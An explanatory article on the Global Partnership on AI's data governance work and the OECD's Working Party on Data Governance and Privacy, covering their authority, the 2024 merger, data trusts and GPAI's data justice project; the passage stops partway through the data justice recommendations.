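# The Global Partnership on AI's data governance work and the OECD Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy

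## Which bodies are involved, and what authority do their reports carry?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international initiative in which governments and outside experts work on the responsible development and use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020. Its Data Governance Working Group, made up of independent experts, published reports on how organisations should share and control the data behind AI systems. The group's most notable reports cover data trusts, in which independent trustees look after data on behalf of the people who contribute it, and data justice, which concerns how fairly different groups are treated when others collect and use data about them.

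The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, works on questions related to those of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Its Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy (WPDGP) brings together government delegates who deal with privacy and data policy. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI, and OECD websites now host GPAI reports from before and after that date. These reports differ considerably in authority. Some present only the views of the experts who wrote them, while governments have approved others. Neither kind is legally binding, unlike legislation such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

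### What data governance means for AI

Data governance covers the rules, institutions and technical methods that determine who may collect data, who may use it and for what, and when they must delete it. It matters for AI because gaps or errors in the data used to build a model tend to carry over into the model. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) gives the example of researchers during the pandemic who lacked datasets that joined socio-economic information with health records and genomic data. Filling such a gap requires hospitals, laboratories and statistical offices to share their data without exposing patients' private information.

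The group planned to work on this through technical, legal and organisational approaches. Technical approaches include privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while limiting what they learn about individuals. Legal approaches draw on intellectual property and data protection law, and organisational approaches use new institutions such as data trusts or common data spaces.

The boundary between data governance and AI governance in general is blurry. In a 2022 framework paper that the OECD later reposted, GPAI (2025) left model design and the choice of datasets mainly to a separate working group on responsible AI. The data governance group covered the earlier stage of collecting and managing data, with particular attention to the people the data describes. Defence and state security fall outside GPAI's remit. According to the OECD's *Going Digital Guide to Data Governance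 Policy Making*, governments have to balance openness against control, reconcile overlapping or conflicting regulations, and maintain the incentive to invest in data and reuse it.

### GPAI's experts

Before the merger, GPAI consisted of a Council, a Steering Committee and a Multistakeholder Experts Group, which contained the working groups, according to GPAI's FAQ. The OECD hosted its Secretariat, but GPAI was a separate entity.

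The Data Governance Working Group first met on 24 July 2020. Its mandate was to gather evidence, shape research, run applied projects and provide expertise, so that people handle data for AI in ways consistent with human rights, inclusion, innovation and the UN Sustainable Development Goals. The mandate gave it no power to set rules, but the group said in its first report that it hoped "to influence the policy recommendations created by the OECD".

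By its own counts, the group grew from 27 experts in 2020 to 35 a year later (GPAI, *Data Governance Working Group Report*, 2021) and then to 43 (GPAI, *Data Governance Working Group Report*, 2022). Its first co-chairs were Jeni Tennison, then at the Open Data Institute in the UK, and Maja Bogataj Jančič of Slovenia's Intellectual Property Institute. The OECD's page *Working Group on Data Governance* lists Bertrand Monthubert and Shameek Kundu as later co-chairs.

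GPAI members designated some of the experts, and others put themselves forward. All of them acted independently within the group, although several worked for governments. The 2022 list includes people from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Israeli government. About 65% of the members came from science, 23% from civil society and 12% from industry.

CEIMIA, GPAI's centre of expertise in Montreal, provided the first money, which the group called seed funding. The UK's Office for AI added a larger sum in 2021 for the projects on data trusts and data justice, and the Singapore authority contributed in 2022. Outside institutes did much of the research. A consortium led by the University of Edinburgh studied the role of data in AI, the Open Data Institute and India's Aapti Institute worked on data trusts, and the Alan Turing Institute worked on data justice. A government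 could therefore fund a project and have one of its officials in the group without endorsing any of the findings.

### The OECD's government delegates

The OECD Council, which consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, makes the organisation's official decisions. Both the WPDGP and the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) report to the Digital Policy Committee, one of the committees under the Council. The committee dates from 1982 and has had several names. It became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy in 2014 and the Digital Policy Committee in 2024.

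The OECD created the WPDGP when it replaced a single working party on security and privacy with two, one for each subject, according to a footnote in its *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines* (2021). The old working party was still meeting in November 2018, and the WPDGP was discussing drafts by November 2019. That month the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2019), announced that its deputy commissioner, Steve Wood, would chair the WPDGP, and mentioned practical guidance on AI as one of the working party's tasks.

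Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) describes the mandate of the OECD Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy (WPDGP) in *The Agency's participation in international fora* (2024). The AEPD takes part in the group's meetings, which are held in Paris twice a year. The WPDGP helps the Digital Policy Committee develop and promote evidence-based policy on data governance and privacy. It analyses data flows and data-driven business models, and encourages regulators to cooperate across sectors and borders. Much of its work concerns the OECD Privacy Guidelines of 1980, the first internationally agreed privacy principles. In 2021 the OECD's Secretary-General proposed that the Council ask the committee, working through the WPDGP, to help countries apply the Guidelines and to report back in five years.

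AIGO is newer: according to OECD (2024), the committee created it in early 2022 by turning an informal expert group on national AI policies into an official body. Its delegates are mostly national officials in charge of AI policy. The OECD says AIGO's main priority is to help governments put the 2019 OECD AI Principles into practice. The remaining expert groups stayed informal, in a network called ONE AI. They advise the OECD but cannot make official decisions or issue guidance in its name.

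### Writing in one's own name, and writing for approval

The two ways of working differ in how long they take to produce a text. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, led the GPAI group's first framework paper on data governance. The group had a draft on 22 September 2020, published a trial version on 3 November with two weeks for comments, and presented the result at a summit in December. No government had to agree to the text. According to its opening notice, the working group's own report for that summit reflects "the personal opinions of GPAI experts".

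The WPDGP's review of the Privacy Guidelines went more slowly than the GPAI paper. Officials from 28 countries that adhere to the Guidelines, and from three others, answered a questionnaire in 2019, and an advisory group of more than 60 experts contributed. Delegates discussed a first draft in November 2019 and revised versions in April and November 2020. The parent committee then collected further comments and approved the review on 12 March 2021 for transmission to the Council. The process took sixteen months from first draft to committee approval, against less than three for the GPAI paper. This comparison slightly favours GPAI, because the review involved deciding whether to reopen a standard on which many national privacy laws rest. (The countries overwhelmingly preferred to leave the Guidelines as they were and write more guidance on applying them.) Even so, most of the extra time went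 on obtaining governments' agreement, which the GPAI paper does not have.

Approved OECD texts usually include a statement near the front that the committee "approved and declassified" them, meaning that delegates accepted the text and released it to the public. The OECD used these words for the *Going Digital Guide*, which the committee approved on 27 September 2022.

Approval gives a text standing, but not necessarily influence. The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), which covers 2009 to 2020, rated the committee's relevance as high but its direct effect on policy, measured in numbers, as moderate. Interviews for the evaluation gave a more favourable picture. The evaluation also found that fewer delegates were attending from national capitals. Expert work can reach governments without a vote, and the OECD had an observer in the GPAI working group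 from the start.

### The merger of 2024

The OECD hosted GPAI under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members negotiated that year but did not agree on a replacement, so they extended the arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. GPAI's Secretariat set out the solution in a concept note written at the members' request, GPAI(2024)5/REV2 (GPAI, 2024).

A small working group, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it gave GPAI's Executive Council two options: keep GPAI's governance and move its Secretariat out of the OECD, or form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body that day. On 26 June it approved the final plan and sent it to ministers for approval by 28 June, two days before the hosting agreement expired, with silence counting as consent. The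 merger followed in July, with the concept note annexed to a declaration in New Delhi.

People inside GPAI had already complained about the old arrangement. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group* (2023), the experts report that their chair and the support centres proposed a town hall meeting to "bring down the barriers between Experts and Members". The concept note reflects a more administrative concern among members about paying for a Secretariat that overlapped with the OECD's. In 2022, the Data Governance Working Group had called for a better balance between science, civil society and industry.

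The merger deals most fully with the duplication. One Secretariat at the OECD now serves everyone, and the cost to members has fallen. Countries that do not contribute to the OECD's core budget pay EUR 20 000 a year, compared with the EUR 54 000 that members had been paying towards the GPAI Secretariat. OECD countries fund the work through the core budget. The merger only partly addresses the distance between experts and governments, since co-chairs of the expert groups attend the governing bodies' meetings but have no say in the final decision. To improve balance among the experts, the Secretariat may invite additional people from other disciplines, regions and stakeholder groups, but the plan sets no quotas.

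Governments run the new body, the integrated partnership, at three levels:

- The Plenary, in which all members sit, meets at least twice a year. It adopts the programme of work, admits new members and approves reports, always by consensus.
- The Steering Group, a smaller set of countries and stakeholders, prepares proposals between Plenary meetings and takes no decisions.
- The Council brings together ministers, who give general direction and endorse what the Plenary has done.

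Below them is a single expert community, which the partnership formed by combining GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group with ONE AI. CEIMIA and the corresponding centres in Paris and Tokyo belong to it, and each has a seat on the Steering Group.

All members take part as equals, whether or not they belong to the OECD. This was a concession to countries such as India, which would otherwise have joined an organisation whose rules others had written. The concession is limited, because the partnership works under the OECD's rules of procedure and its budget is part of an overall OECD budget.

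GPAI had 46 member countries, plus the European Union, by mid-2026, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Eight of the countries are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. New members need the consent of all existing members and must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, which contains the AI Principles. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), applicants could instead commit to principles in GPAI's own annex.

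### How a report gets the GPAI name

Under the concept note, a report in the programme of work passes through these steps:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
3. The Secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary comments on the text, or approves and declassifies it.
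5. The Secretariat publishes the report with the GPAI and OECD logos.

The experts have less control over the text than they did in the old working group. They used to write or commission a report and present it at a summit, but now they advise a Secretariat that writes for governments. Because the Plenary decides by consensus, any member can also hold up a passage it dislikes. The advantage for the experts is that governments have accepted the finished text as their own.

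The concept note also keeps a way for experts to work outside the programme, under what it calls an "affiliated brand".

| | Programme of work | Affiliated brand |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | The Secretariat, with experts | Experts, sometimes with a support centre |
| Role of members | Approve the text by consensus | Have three weeks to comment on the proposal |
| Money from the partnership's budget | Yes | No |
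| Appearance | GPAI and OECD logos | A related but distinct visual identity |

Members comment on an affiliated project before the work begins. The note includes no step for them to approve the finished text, no veto, and no rule for what happens if a member objects to the use of the brand. A report from such a project has about as much authority as the working group's earlier reports, with the advantage that its cover should make its status clear.

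### The WPDGP's place outside the merger

The concept note ties GPAI closely to AIGO. The Slovak chair of AIGO co-chaired the Plenary with India for the rest of 2024, and the countries on AIGO's steering bureau joined the first Steering Group. The note does not name the WPDGP. On paper, this arrangement put GPAI's data governance experts with the OECD's AI officials rather than its privacy officials. The WPDGP continued to report to the Digital Policy Committee, and in September 2024 the Spanish authority still described it as the OECD's main group for the protection of personal data.

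The closest the note comes to linking the two bodies is a footnote that lists an OECD expert group on AI, data and privacy among the groups due to join the common expert community. That group is advisory and cannot commit the WPDGP's delegates to anything. So the Plenary's approval of a report on data is not approval by the WPDGP, even where the same governments sit in both. A joint OECD report on AI and privacy has since brought the two lines of work together.

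### The disclaimer on the earlier reports

The OECD keeps the working group's reports in an online archive. According to a disclaimer at the top, GPAI planned these reports before the merger, so GPAI and OECD members did not approve them, and readers should not take them to reflect members' positions. The disclaimer applies to all the group's main reports on data trusts and data justice. Nobody had asked governments to decide on the reports, so the lack of approval does not imply rejection.

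A report's date is not a reliable guide to its status. The archive includes reports from November 2024, March 2025 and June 2025, well after the merger, but the same disclaimer applies to them because they were planned before it. A government that cites any of these reports is citing expert advice, regardless of the logo.

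## What is a data trust, and did GPAI's tests show that it can work?

Data stewardship means collecting, keeping and sharing data on behalf of others, including deciding who may use it and for what. Interest in it grew out of two problems that the Open Data Institute (ODI) calls data hoarding and data fearing. Some organisations withhold data because they misjudge its value or the risks of sharing it, and some people avoid services or refuse consent because they distrust the way others handle their data. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* gives the example of a UK plan to open the health records of 55 million people to planners and researchers, which the government postponed after critics objected that patients had no meaningful say.

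Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, proposed data trusts in 2016 to give people that say. In 2019 he and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix worked out a version that groups of people would set up for themselves. Others used the term for quite different things. Sidewalk Labs, a company planning a new neighbourhood in Toronto, wanted a "civic data trust" to govern what the area's sensors and cameras recorded, but the project collapsed in 2020. In July 2021 the Data Governance Working Group settled on a definition close to Delacroix and Lawrence's. Lawrence also co-led the group's data trusts project, so its assessment of the idea was not independent.

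### The 2021 definition

The definition combines five elements:

- Members pool data, or their data rights. These are legal rights over data, such as the right to see it, to move it to another service or to demand its deletion.
- The pool lets members negotiate terms of use as a group with anyone who wants the data. A company can ignore one customer's conditions more easily than those of ten thousand.
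- Independent trustees oversee the arrangement. The working group had professional managers in mind.
- The trustees owe fiduciary duties, which means that the law obliges them to act loyally and carefully in the members' interest.
- Technical, legal and policy safeguards make proper use easier and misuse harder. Privacy-enhancing technologies are one kind of technical safeguard.

A data trust differs from other arrangements mainly in its trustees' fiduciary duties. Under English law, trustees owe more than reasonable care. They may take a fee but not a secret profit, and a court can remove disloyal trustees or make them give up their gains. These duties matter because members hand over decisions to trustees, who usually know far more about data than they do.

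The working group turned the definition into five tasks in a 2021 blog post, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, which has the same title as the longer report. A trust has to give members a platform for agreeing terms, appoint expert trustees, bind them with fiduciary duties, negotiate how the data is used, and prevent or remedy breaches. The researchers who later surveyed existing projects added a sixth task, providing a platform for pooling the data.

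### Cooperatives and information fiduciaries

A data cooperative also pools data, but its members run it. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative for health data, charged members a one-off fee of CHF 40 when GPAI's researchers described it in 2021. An ethics board reviewed each request for data before the general assembly voted on it, with one vote per member. Each person still decided whether to take part in an approved project. Driver's Seat, a cooperative of American ride-hailing and delivery drivers, left more to a board on which workers held at least 51% of the seats. It sold combined mobility data to public agencies, and members were entitled to at least 51% of the profits. Neither cooperative relied on independent trustees, so members ran no risk of a bad trustee, but they had to put in time themselves or elect people who would.

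The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that large technology companies should themselves become "information fiduciaries", owing their users the kind of loyalty that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. James Grimmelmann added that any definition of loyalty for these companies would be either too rigid or too broad.

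Khan and Pozen's objection largely does not apply to a data trust, because the trustee is a third party rather than the company that profits from the data. Grimmelmann's objection is harder to answer, because trustees also need to know what loyalty requires when their members want different things. The legal review that GPAI commissioned left open what an outvoted minority in a trust could do.

### Can a trust hold data?

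Lawyers were already arguing over whether trust law suited data before GPAI began its work on data trusts. In 2019 the ODI ran pilots on food waste, wildlife poaching and urban mobility. Its legal advisers, the academic Chris Reed and the firms BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons, concluded that trust law was unsuitable. A trust needs property for its trustees to hold, and in their view data is not property in the required sense. They also warned that trustees must serve a defined group, so sharing data to benefit the general public might breach the trustees' duty.

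Three other legal scholars, Jeremiah Lau, James Penner and Benjamin Wong, replied that trusts already hold intangible things. A bank balance, for example, is only a right to payment from the bank. Ben McFarlane of Oxford thought it hardly mattered whether data is property. If A owes B money under a contract, B can place the right to receive that money in a trust. People could likewise place their rights over data in a trust, including their rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and trustees could assert these rights collectively. Delacroix and Lawrence take the same view. As for the defined group, GPAI notes that charitable trusts in England, India and Australia may serve the public at large.

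McFarlane's argument answers the objection from trust law, but people can place their data rights in trust only if data protection law lets them part with those rights. GPAI reads the GDPR as not letting people transfer or pool their data rights. A recital in the EU's draft Data Governance Act of 2020 said that people cannot relinquish these rights. Members might instead keep their rights and authorise a trustee to exercise them, as South Korean law allows for some requests.

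### The survey of existing projects

GPAI commissioned the ODI and India's Aapti Institute to find out what already existed. Between August and October 2021, they sent a questionnaire to about 100 people and shared it through newsletters, social media and the working group. They received 45 responses, 22 from practitioners who were building or running data stewardship projects and 23 from experts on the subject. Nearly three quarters of respondents worked in Europe, particularly in the UK.

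Most respondents (82%) agreed with the working group's definition. One who disagreed wanted it to state whom the trustees owe their duties to. Others thought that requiring fiduciary duties and several kinds of safeguards was too demanding, and one saw no need for an independent trustee.

The practitioners said their projects performed, on average, between four and five of the six functions. Appointing expert trustees was clearly the least common. Only one respondent had looked into using trust law. Half of the projects had 1,000 members or fewer, and most depended on grants, public money or private investment.

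Seven practitioners said that their projects performed all six functions, so the researchers looked at these more closely:

- One respondent had not named the project.
- PLACE and the Donate your Data Foundation were not yet active.
- Sightline Innovation and PolyPoly developed technology for data trusts and were not trusts themselves.
- DataYogi preferred not to define itself as a data trust.
- Worker Info Exchange, which stewards data for gig workers, showed no clear evidence of trustees with fiduciary duties. It agreed that it did not meet the definition.

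According to the Open Data Institute's summary, the research found strong interest in data trusts but no current examples in practice. In *Creating real-world data trusts*, the working group acknowledged that the role of trustees needed further development.

The sample of 45 was small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence of opinion in general. The respondents already worked on data stewardship, and many had a stake in its success. The 82% amounts to about 37 people. The researchers also inferred that interest was concentrated in Europe and North America, where 37 of the respondents were based, but this may simply reflect whom the questionnaire reached. The number of functions per project is weak evidence too, because the practitioners reported it themselves and the researchers checked only those who claimed all six.

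The failure to find a full data trust is more informative, because the questionnaire went to people who were especially likely to know of one. Some respondents also complained about the lack of working examples. The questionnaire could still have missed a trust outside the respondents' networks.

### The legal review of 11 jurisdictions

The Aapti Institute also studied whether existing law would support data trusts. It compared Germany, England and Wales, India, Canada, South Africa, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, Brazil and Ghana. It left out the United States, which regulates personal data sector by sector. The researchers looked for three building blocks:

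- Data rights and protections, including rights of access, portability and erasure, and ideally a way for someone else to exercise them.
- Data-sharing policies, such as common formats and standards, without which a right to move data is of little practical use.
- Fiduciary obligations, or something equivalent, that courts or regulators can enforce.

Each building block had four measures, which the researchers rated on a scale from "poorly defined" to "robust". The ratings describe how ready a country's law is for data trusts, and GPAI warns against reading them as a verdict on its data laws as a whole. The contrasts between three of the jurisdictions show what the researchers were looking for:

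| | Data rights | Data sharing | Trusts and fiduciary duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Access, portability and erasure, following the GDPR | National strategy in place, but rules across sectors need more certainty | The most suitable setting, as the origin of trust law |
| Germany | Robust rights under the GDPR, but no power to transfer them to a trust | Robust, with shared European infrastructure under development | No equivalent trust law; similar duties can arise by contract |
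| South Korea | Access, correction and erasure, but no general portability right; representatives may file requests | Early government investment and a personal data scheme, MyData | Trust Act with a broad idea of property; its application to data rights is uncertain |

These assessments date from 2021, when Canada, India and South Korea were considering changes to their data protection laws. The UK took its data rights from the GDPR, so the doubt about transferring them applies in England as well as in Germany, which qualifies the favourable view of England.

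A data trust is harder to build outside English trust law. A German data trust might need a separate contract with each participant. Brazilian law does not recognise trusts, although it grants many of the necessary data rights. In Ghana, the clearest fiduciary duties are those of company directors, who owe them to the company and not to its shareholders. India's 1882 trust statute requires trust property to be transferable, and data rights may not qualify. Quebec is more promising, even though it has a civil law system. A Quebec trust holds property for a purpose and does not need an owner, which avoids much of the dispute over whether anyone can own data.

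People may also be unable to do what the law allows. In a September 2020 survey in Brazil, 70% of respondents had not heard of the country's new data protection law. The researchers concluded that many countries would do better to use cooperatives or other forms of stewardship than to overhaul their laws to fit data trusts.

### Three climate cases

In its 2021 report, GPAI hoped to develop pilots "ready to operationalise in the climate space". It followed this with a feasibility study, *Enabling Data Sharing for Social Benefit Through Data Trusts: Data Trusts in Climate*. The ODI and the Aapti Institute carried out the study between November 2021 and March 2022, and more than 50 organisations took part.

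The team worked with experts to design three data trusts, for cyclists in London, small farmers in India and indigenous people displaced by climate change in Peru. It assessed them against eight questions:

1. Does the community have an incentive to create a trust?
2. Do its members have the awareness, skills and time to take part?
3. Is there a credible person or organisation to lead the work?
4. Do prospective users want the data, and for clearly defined purposes?
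5. Do members have data rights that they can delegate?
6. Does the law offer a form that can create fiduciary duties?
7. Can the trust control the data technically?
8. Is there money to set up the trust and keep it going?

The London case came out best. A quarter of London's carbon emissions come from transporting people and goods, and cycling is growing. More precise data about cycling is in demand, and cyclists want better routes. Under the design, cyclists would use an app called Positive Cycle to contribute location and motion data to a London Cycling Data Trust. The trustees could include experts on urban sustainability, the digital economy, law and technology. They would decide who could use the data and would also campaign for better cycling infrastructure.

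Suppose a borough wants to redesign a junction and asks the trust for a year's records of journeys through it. The borough would learn little about the junction from one cyclist's records but might learn where that cyclist lives. The trustees could offer combined figures, allow the borough to use them only for the redesign, and ask it to report what it changed as a result. If a navigation company wanted the same figures for a commercial product, the trustees could charge for them or refuse. The cyclists would set the general terms in advance and not need to consider every request.

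The study suggests setting up either a true trust or a company limited by guarantee, a structure that many British non-profits use. The choice affects how well the design fits the definition of a data trust, because company directors generally owe their duties to the company, and cyclists might have less protection than they would as beneficiaries of a trust. The design also depends on whether cyclists can delegate their rights under the UK GDPR, which the legal review had treated as an open question. Philanthropic funders could pay for the trust at first, but it would later need its own income.

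In the Indian case, small farmers would pool their data and receive more tailored advice on how to farm efficiently. Other organisations would gain access to very local agricultural information. The Peruvian trust would look after qualitative data about the displacement of indigenous people. It would share the data with trustworthy organisations and make sure the displaced communities could use it themselves.

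Both cases did less well. GPAI's 2022 report mentions in particular the data rights that a trust would need under local law, and the feasibility study also refers to cultural, technological and economic difficulties. The Aapti Institute's review had already shown the legal obstacle in India, which then had no dedicated data protection law. Small farmers and displaced communities arguably need a strong negotiator more than London's cyclists do, but the conditions for a trust were weaker where they live.

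Even the London result shows only that a design looked feasible to its assessors, not that enough cyclists would join or that trustees would stand up to a large data user. Connected by Data (2022), an organisation led by the working group's co-chair Jeni Tennison, noted that questions about why people would provide their data and who the trustees would be kept recurring in the climate work.

### From data trusts to data institutions

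After the study, the working group looked beyond data trusts. In November 2022 GPAI reported a recommendation to consider existing data institutions that give communities a say but don't need trustees with fiduciary duties. A data institution is any organisation whose job is to steward data for others, so the term covers cooperatives as well as trusts. Not requiring such trustees makes the approach usable in more countries, but it also gives up the legally enforceable loyalty that was the main attraction of data trusts, unless the institution creates a similar duty by other means.

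The group then returned to climate migration, this time in the Lake Chad Basin, which includes parts of Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon. According to GPAI, the lake had shrunk by 90%, and the region's crisis had displaced more than 3.2 million people. The group planned to consult affected communities and work with local organisations on a framework for exchanging migration data. Communities would help decide how others collected, shared and used the data.

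The project built on GPAI's research on data justice and data trusts, included a study in Cameroon, and led to the Trustworthy Data Institutional Framework of 2023. CEIMIA's *Data for Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as a set of fair and ethical practices that data institutions could use in any context. Climate migration is a demanding first case because displaced people have little bargaining power, but a framework developed around one case needs testing in others, such as health or transport, before anyone can call it general.

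In November 2022, the working group had not yet found anyone to build the London trust and was still inviting interested parties to come forward. Other organisations kept working on the idea. The Data Trusts Initiative, in which Delacroix is involved, funds research and pilot projects, according to *Data Trusts Initiative*, a page by ML@CL, a machine learning group at Cambridge. In June 2024, DIAL's *Spotlight on data trusts* was still arguing for data trusts in climate work and calling for investment in data governance models. It is unclear whether anyone has since set up the cycling trust or any other trust that meets the full 2021 definition.

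## What did GPAI mean by data justice, and what did it ask governments to do?

Data trusts suit people who know that others hold data about them and want a say over it. Many other people affected by data may be missing from it altogether, or face decisions based on data about somebody else. The Data Governance Working Group began a project on data justice in 2021 that considered their situation.

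GPAI understood data justice as how fairly groups are "made visible, represented, and empowered as beneficiaries" when others collect and use data to develop AI. It referred to groups deliberately, because its experts thought that data governance had concentrated on legal compliance and individual privacy and had overlooked what AI systems can do to whole communities.

### Why individual privacy was not enough

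*Data Justice Policy Brief* (Gilwald, Howson and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument most fully. Laws such as the GDPR protect information about identifiable people, so their protections largely no longer apply once a company anonymises and combines its customers' records. Yet the combined data is the valuable part, because it reveals patterns that a company can use against anyone who fits them. The GDPR also lets people take their own data to another service, but a ride-hailing driver can do little with only their own trip records, while the platform keeps what it has learned from every driver in the city.

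The brief therefore argues that groups, such as a city's drivers or a region's farmers, should hold rights over data collectively. An expert committee in India had recommended a similar community right in a 2020 draft report. The brief also questions whether voluntary ethics codes can fill the gap, since the people who write them mostly consult other experts and seldom provide for outside audits.

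The argument is stronger for anonymised data than for discrimination, because many countries already prohibit unequal treatment by race or sex, whatever their data protection law covers. But anti-discrimination laws usually apply to a fixed list of characteristics, and an AI system may group people by characteristics that aren't listed.

### A land registry in Karnataka

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, did most of the project's early research. The cases collected there in *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) include Bhoomi, a digital registry of land rights, tenancies and crops in the Indian state of Karnataka. The state's revenue department developed it for tax purposes. Anyone can look up the records online or at a kiosk, and property developers reportedly do so often.

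Critics argue that Dalits, the lowest group in the Hindu caste system, have lost some of their claims to land because of the Bhoomi land registry. Many of these claims are old and well supported, but often by local and historical knowledge rather than official documents. A database with standard fields can't record such evidence, so officials and buyers can dismiss it more easily. People with the skills to search and interpret the registry, who tend to be better off already, gain the most from its openness.

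Individual consent would not have protected a family missing from the registry. Such a family has no entry to agree or object to, and the entries that harm it concern other people, who may be glad to see them published. Copying every official document correctly would not have helped the family either. A right to correct personal data might help someone who can produce a missing deed, but not someone whose evidence the registry cannot record. Before publishing anything, the state would have had to decide what besides official documents should count as proof and who was likely to be left out.

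### The six pillars

To help people notice such problems early, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, proposed six "pillars". These amount to the following questions for a policymaker or developer:

| Pillar | Question | What the answer should take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Who controls the data, and whose interests does that serve? | Influence over laws, infrastructure and habits, as well as over single decisions |
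| Equity | Should anyone collect this data in the first place? | Accurate data can still serve an oppressive purpose |
| Access | Who benefits, and what would others need in order to benefit too? | Skills, money and computing power, and the effects of past wrongs |
| Identity | Do the categories fit the people in them? | Labels such as "non-white" that merge very different groups |
| Participation | Can the people affected change the project or refuse it? | Being consulted may only lend support to a harmful plan |
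| Knowledge | Whose knowledge counts? | Local experience alongside technical expertise |

The power pillar is the most elaborate. It covers the obvious power to make decisions, as when a public agency uses a risk model to allocate social services, and the power to influence which decisions are possible, as when a technology company lobbies for light regulation. Leslie and colleagues add two less visible kinds of power, which work through beliefs that lead people to accept arrangements that harm them and through expert methods that make the existing order look normal.

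On equity, they object to statistics that describe a disadvantaged community only by its problems, and they want communities to help choose what to measure, including their strengths. A school authority that records only truancy and exam failure among Indigenous pupils, for instance, would learn little about what helps those pupils do well.

### How the pillars differ from earlier accounts

Academic work on data justice dates from about 2014. In 2017, the scholar Linnet Taylor combined several strands of this work and defined data justice as fairness in how people are "made visible, represented and treated" because of the digital data they produce. Taylor's framework had three pillars: visibility, engagement with technology, and non-discrimination. GPAI's definition clearly builds on Taylor's, but it refers to groups instead of people and to empowerment instead of fair treatment.

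Leslie and colleagues departed further from Taylor than the working group did. They read Taylor's idea of engagement as mainly the freedom to use or decline a technology and to share in its benefits, and they wanted people to help decide what gets built as well. They also thought earlier scholars had focused too much on the era of big data. Injustice through data is much older than AI. Slaveholders in the United States used detailed records to extract more work from enslaved people, and racial statistics later came to support eugenics.

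They also criticised the field for relying on Western universities, and drew on other traditions such as the African philosophy of ubuntu, which understands people through their relationships. They acknowledged that a project run from a Western institution could repeat the same fault. Some of this only shifted the emphasis of earlier work. Taylor had already called for a global approach and had borrowed from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum the idea that justice depends on what people are able to do and be.

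Unlike the working group, Leslie and colleagues declined to define data justice. They argued that its meaning depends on context and offered the pillars as aids to reflection.

### How the team did the work

The plan appears in the Alan Turing Institute's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021), an interim report for GPAI's Paris summit. The team would review the literature, including academic work and statements by activists, and then write guides based on the review and public engagement. The finished review covers seven themes, including the geopolitics of data and Indigenous data sovereignty.

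The institute chose 12 partner organisations from over 40 applicants. The partners included Internet Bolivia, Open Data China and the Women of Uganda Network. GPAI described the partners as representing low- and middle-income countries, although one, Digital Natives Academy, works in New Zealand, a high-income country. The partners assessed the pillars and the draft questions for the guides, and each wrote its own report. GPAI says the reports drew on consultations in Asia, Latin America, Africa and Oceania. *Data Justice in Practice*, the guide for developers, says the partners' criticism shaped the work and would guide later editions (Leslie, Katell et al., 2022).

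The team also ran an online survey and received 28 responses, including the partners' own. Twenty-six respondents agreed with Taylor's definition, but many found faults in it. Some said it was too broad or left terms such as fairness unexplained. Others wanted it to deal with colonial history, or objected that it treated people as passive objects of data collection. The power and participation pillars address much of this criticism.

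The survey is weak evidence of what people around the world think. It reached 13 countries, but most responses came from the UK, Chile and Uganda, and 21 of the 28 respondents held advanced degrees. Their views also shifted after they saw examples of activism. When the team first asked for three words to describe data justice, "access" and "inclusion" were among the most common answers, but "power" and "sovereignty" later replaced them. The partners' consultations are probably better evidence, because these organisations already worked with local communities.

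### The three guides

The institute released consultation drafts of three guides in March 2022. A UK government minister launched them, along with the review and the case repository, before an audience of 600 at the institute's AI UK event.

The developers' guide covers an AI project from planning through data collection and testing to use. At each stage, developers consider the pillars together with more familiar principles, including safety, accountability, fairness and explainability. A team working on facial recognition would first ask whether anyone should build the system. If the project went ahead, the team would check whose faces the training images show. It would also test the system separately on women with darker skin, because error rates can be acceptable for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall but high for darker-skinned women. The guide also helps teams decide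 whom to involve and how closely.

The policymakers' guide, *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), has questions for each stage of making a policy. In its interim report, the institute planned the guide partly for officials from rich countries, who may not notice how a lack of money and technical staff weakens other countries in international negotiations on data. The third guide, also titled *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), is for communities that want to apply the pillars themselves.

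### The ten recommendations

The working group then decided it needed something shorter. It published two primers, on social and economic justice, and the policy brief in November 2022. Research ICT Africa, a South African research organisation, and the Indian non-profit IT for Change did most of the writing. According to Research ICT Africa's *Putting data justice into practice* (2022), the brief framed a session at GPAI's Tokyo summit on whether AI could respect rights and ethics and still be unjust.

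The brief ends with ten recommendations, which fall into six groups:

- Governments should base data regulation on individual and collective rights. These include rights to benefit from data, to take it elsewhere, to help govern it and to stay out of it.
- Affected communities should take part in designing and running data systems, and governments should adapt general rules to local conditions. (Two recommendations.)
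- Marginalised groups should have access to skills, connectivity, computing power and data. Competition and trade law should stop dominant companies from hoarding data, and governments should support collective stewardship, of which data trusts are one form. (Three recommendations.)
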